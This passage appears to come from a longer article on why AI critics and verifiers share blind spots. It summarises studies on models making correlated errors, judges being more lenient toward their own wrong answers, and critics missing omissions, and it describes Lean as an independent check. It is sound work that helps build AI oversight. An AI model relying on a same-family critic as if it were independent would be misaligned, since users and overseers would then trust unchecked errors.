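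Axiom's results therefore don't show how many of the 34 problems a critic would have found by reading the papers. Axiom plans to publish its list of errors, which could serve as the answer key for a test of this. Researchers could give the original papers, without the list, to critics and to group theorists, and count the errors and false alarms from each group. The critics would have to be models trained without the list.

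## Errors that critics share with people and with other models

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first missed. Two checkers share a blind spot when they miss the same errors more often than they would if their misses were independent.

Suppose two critics read 100 flawed chains and each misses 30 of the errors. If their misses are independent, the second critic misses 30% of the 30 errors that the first missed and catches the other 21. If it misses 70% of those 30 instead, it catches only 9, even though each critic's individual score is the same in both cases.

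*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) expresses the excess as the ratio of the observed share of joint misses to the product of the separate miss rates. Independent critics have a ratio of 1, while the second pair above has 0.21 / 0.09, or about 2.3. Zhou and Lin tested three small open models from 2024 and 2025 on short factual claims that contained a wrong number or a wrong name. All three models accepted the same 15.9% of the claims with wrong numbers, 3.13 times the share expected if their misses were independent. For wrong names the ratio was 18.13, but all three accepted the same claim only 3.1% of the time. The ratio can be large even when joint misses are rare, so both the ratio and the share of joint misses are needed.

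Two critics can have a ratio above 1 without reasoning alike, because some errors are hard for both. Suppose that half the errors are easy and each critic misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Even if their misses are independent within each half, both critics miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. Each critic misses 30% of all errors, so independence across the whole set would give only 9%. The user is exposed to the shared misses whatever their cause, but the remedy may differ. A critic with different training may catch errors that the others miss through a shared habit, while hard errors may need a stronger critic or another method.

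### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another of 349 models, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

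Shared errors affect critics because a critic often checks a solution by solving the problem itself. If it makes the same mistake as the generator, the wrong answer will look right. Kim and colleagues tested this by grading models against another model's answers. Each answer key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that produced it, because wrong answers they shared with that model counted as correct.

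Many of those models are now old, including Llama 3.1 from 2024. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converted the correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

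effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors (0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones). With nine models and φ = 0.391, this gives about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

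In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a second task with more clear-cut answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure of 3.51 effective votes for ten open models, but changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors there either.

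Critics that work in different ways can also make the same mistakes. A PRM outputs a score without writing anything, while a written critic reasons first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two kinds of judge that differ in a similar way. Two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, output probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Three language models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, explained their verdicts. All five graded essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria.

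On Jev's 84 most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these language models therefore helped little, raising accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. These judgements are partly subjective, though. Where several people had rated the same text, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Whether a step in algebra is wrong is less a matter of opinion, so the result may not fully apply to PRMs and critics of mathematics.

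Two other studies seem to show much less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found an average overlap of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether this is low depends on how often the models err. If overlap means the number of errors two models share divided by the number made by at least one of them, two independent critics that are each wrong 30% of the time would have an overlap of 17.6%. If each were wrong 10% of the time, the overlap would be 5.3%, and the reported figures would be far above what chance would produce.

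*Theoria* (2026) compared its method, which checks a solution as a series of small rewrites, with two judges that read solutions whole. At least one of the three made an error on 15 problems, but all three failed on only 2 of them. This sample is small, but both studies show that different critics often fail on different items. A second critic can therefore be useful even if its errors correlate with the first's.

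### Models checking their own work

A critic is likely to share the most errors with the generator when both are the same model. *QED* (2026), an AI system for writing proofs, first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The critic had no access to the generator's earlier reasoning but still often missed subtle flaws, so *QED* switched to a more independent check.

Such misses lower the accuracy of the answers a critic accepts. Suppose a generator answers 70 of 100 problems correctly and a critic accepts all 70 right answers. If the critic misses 30% of the 30 wrong answers, it accepts 79 answers, of which 89% are right. If it misses 70% of them, it accepts 91 answers, of which 77% are right, a much smaller improvement on the generator's 70%.

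Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much having a critic check answers improves results, using 37 open models on nine problem sets, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Critics accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions were more similar to their own. Training models to reason made them better at judging other families' answers, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

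The errors that a strong model still makes may be hard for anyone to spot. In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (all 2025) check proofs written by all three. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini's proofs than in the other two models' proofs, so blindness to its own errors can't be the only reason Gemini missed them. Gemini's errors must also have been more subtle. All three models found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Gemini may also be more lenient towards its own reasoning in general, since it accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs and only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

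Pandit and colleagues also measured what share of the steps in a proof each model wrote correctly, and what share of those same steps it judged correctly when checking the proof. The share was usually higher for checking, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But the test is lenient, because a critic that accepts every step gets the same result on both measures. A higher share for checking means only that the critic flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

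Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated the two explanations by having each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had produced them. Their analysis allowed for some critics being more lenient and some generators' errors being harder to spot. All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher. At these ratios, a critic that would accept half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

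That study tested small open models on questions about medical images, so the size of the effect may differ in mathematics. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem afresh didn't help much, because the model repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. A narrower question worked better. The model picked out one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the right ones.

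A model that agrees with itself is not necessarily more reliable. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Models that agreed with themselves more often on a second look also tended to reproduce more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

### Missing steps

Omissions seem to be hard for both people and models. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations and removed a necessary premise, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Six models then looked for the same flaws, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers tested for a later version of the study.

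| Planted flaw | Caught by people | Caught by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so they probably caught some of the omissions by guessing. Repeating the check didn't stop models from missing omissions. In a test with five readings of each explanation, 58% of the omissions were missed in all five, while every contradiction was caught in every reading.

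The study doesn't report whether people and models missed the same individual omissions. But if both find one kind of error harder to catch, they will share more misses than their overall miss rates would predict if their misses were independent. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of omissions and contradictions. A person catches them at the rates in the table, and a critic catches 40% of the omissions and 90% of the contradictions. Even if their misses are independent within each kind, both will miss 19.7% of the errors, compared with the 16.0% predicted from their overall miss rates. About 92% of the errors that both miss will be omissions.

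A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements, but can spot an omission only by knowing what should have been there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing premises may also have seemed too obvious to state, and ignoring those would be reasonable. Experts can catch omissions when they have official solutions and plenty of time, as the annotators for Hard2Verify did. They found missing cases in proofs that the open model Seed-OSS-36B had accepted.

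*AdvancedMathBench* suggests a related weakness, since nearly 90% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2-Preview-35B missed had errors in reasoning or in the structure of the argument. A critic has to consider the whole argument to find such errors, and checking that each line is valid may not be enough. Without knowing how common these errors were among all the flawed proofs, though, one can't tell whether they were harder to catch than other kinds.

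*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested critics on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made later ones subtler, partly by deleting information. The table shows five systems from different providers, run between March and June 2026.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
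| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial review tool) | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial review tool) | 30 | 125 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest of all the systems tested. Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the general models alone caught 91. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

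All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the study's preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had measured anything else, but no system raised the question. If the five systems in the table had missed errors independently, all five would have missed about 2 of the 100 (0.29 × 0.40 × 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.70 ≈ 0.02), but they all missed at least seven. The two commercial tools may rely on general models from the same developers, which would explain part of the excess.

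Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the 93 doesn't show that a critic would be usable. The eleven systems on the study's main list made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, and someone would have to sort the real faults from the rest. Another language model decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of these decisions by hand. No people searched the papers for comparison, so the result shows a weakness that the systems share, but it doesn't show whether human reviewers share it.

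### Choosing and testing a second critic

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to use more than one critic:

1. **Collect chains with known errors, as well as sound ones.** Include omissions, for example by deleting a necessary case or condition and asking an expert to confirm that the argument needs it.
2. **Run each critic separately.** Record its misses for each kind of error and its false alarms.
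3. **Count the errors that both critics miss.** Compare this with the number expected under independence before paying for the second critic.
4. **Try critics from different developers first.** Choose between them by their measured overlap, because a different developer's name doesn't guarantee different errors.
5. **Repeat the test when the models or the material change.**

The prompt can change the results of the first two steps. In a separate test by Park and colleagues, a general prompt caught 31% of omissions, while one that listed the kinds of error to look for caught 79%. Both raised false alarms on 20% of sound explanations. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90%, but its false alarm rate was 50%. It therefore makes sense to start with the prompt that lists kinds of error, and to use the omissions prompt only if someone can review the errors it flags.

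The third step matters because everyday use doesn't reveal joint misses. To save work, people often have two critics read everything and send only their disagreements to a person, who then never sees the errors that both critics miss. In Zhou and Lin's test on wrong numbers, sending only the disputed claims for a further check left 20.1% of the false claims accepted. Checking every accepted claim against a trusted reference removed all of them, though this was a best case because the reference directly contradicted the claim.

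The reference made the three small models worse at catching claims that contradicted themselves. By majority vote, they wrongly accepted about 1% of these claims without the reference and about 14% with it, perhaps because they concentrated on comparing the claim with the reference. A panel that had done well on self-contradictory claims without references accepted 42.9% of the false claims when the errors were wrong numbers instead. A critic that rarely misses one kind of error may therefore often miss another, so the test needs to cover the errors that matter in practice.

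A different model can prevent serious mistakes even if it isn't fully independent. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran a proof-writing system on an open mathematical problem, with three models as critics. One critic approved three claimed solutions that GPT rejected, and the system would have announced all three if it had relied on that critic alone. The system also counted unusable responses as rejections. In 10 of 12 rounds, at least one critic failed to return a usable verdict, so no proof could have passed in those rounds. Such systems need to count failed responses separately from rejections so that users don't mistake a malfunctioning critic for a strict one.

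Changing the procedure can also help when the model stays the same, as when Naik and colleagues took a vote over several prompts. Sun found that three simpler critics built on GPT-5.4 repeatedly accepted the same invalid proof, so their misses weren't random. Sun's step-by-step agent, built on the same model, caught the flaw.

An independent check that is more reliable than the critics should be able to overrule them, not just add one more vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) used a panel of seven language models to judge programs by majority vote, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running some tests on the program. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points in cases where the models had split 4–3, but the panel's verdict never changed when at least five agreed, because one vote can't overturn a 5–2 majority. In the main experiment, 370 of the panel's 569 errors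 came from these larger majorities.

### A proof checker as an independent check

For mathematics, Lean can provide this kind of check. It applies fixed rules and isn't trained on text, so persuasive wording can't change its result, and there is no reason to expect it to share a language model's errors.

*M2F* (2026), a system that translates textbooks and papers into Lean, exposed a fault that checks by language models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had missed. The fault emerged when the system tried to prove a formal statement from a set of test problems. The statement was inconsistent, so it had no valid proof. But attempting a proof exposes a faulty statement only when the statement can't be proved. A statement that is true but differs in meaning from the original can pass without any warning.

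The baker's chain shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes the same mistake as the generator, halving the original 60 eggs on Tuesday instead of the remaining 40, and translates the problem accordingly. Lean will then certify that

60 − 20 − 30 − 15 = −5.

The calculation is correct, but it describes a different problem. The translation can even hide evidence of the error. If the model uses natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean evaluates 10 − 15 as 0 rather than an impossible −5 eggs.

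Lean therefore certifies the steps, but a reader still has to confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original. The reader has to check the definitions, the conclusion and the assumptions, including any that the translator added. Axiom's agents repeatedly added assumptions. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so checking it takes far less work than checking every step. A person who knows the subject should do this, because a second language model may misread the problem in the same way as the first.

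A rejection by Lean also needs interpretation because, as *Magenta* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether the mathematics or the translation into Lean was wrong. Magenta uses a language model to decide, and then revises either the reasoning or the Lean code. A shared blind spot can again affect that decision. If the model attributes a real mathematical error to the translation, the system will keep rewriting the code and leave the faulty step in place. Before a failed Lean proof can be used as evidence of an error in the original chain, someone has to match the failed line to the written step and check that the two make the same claim.
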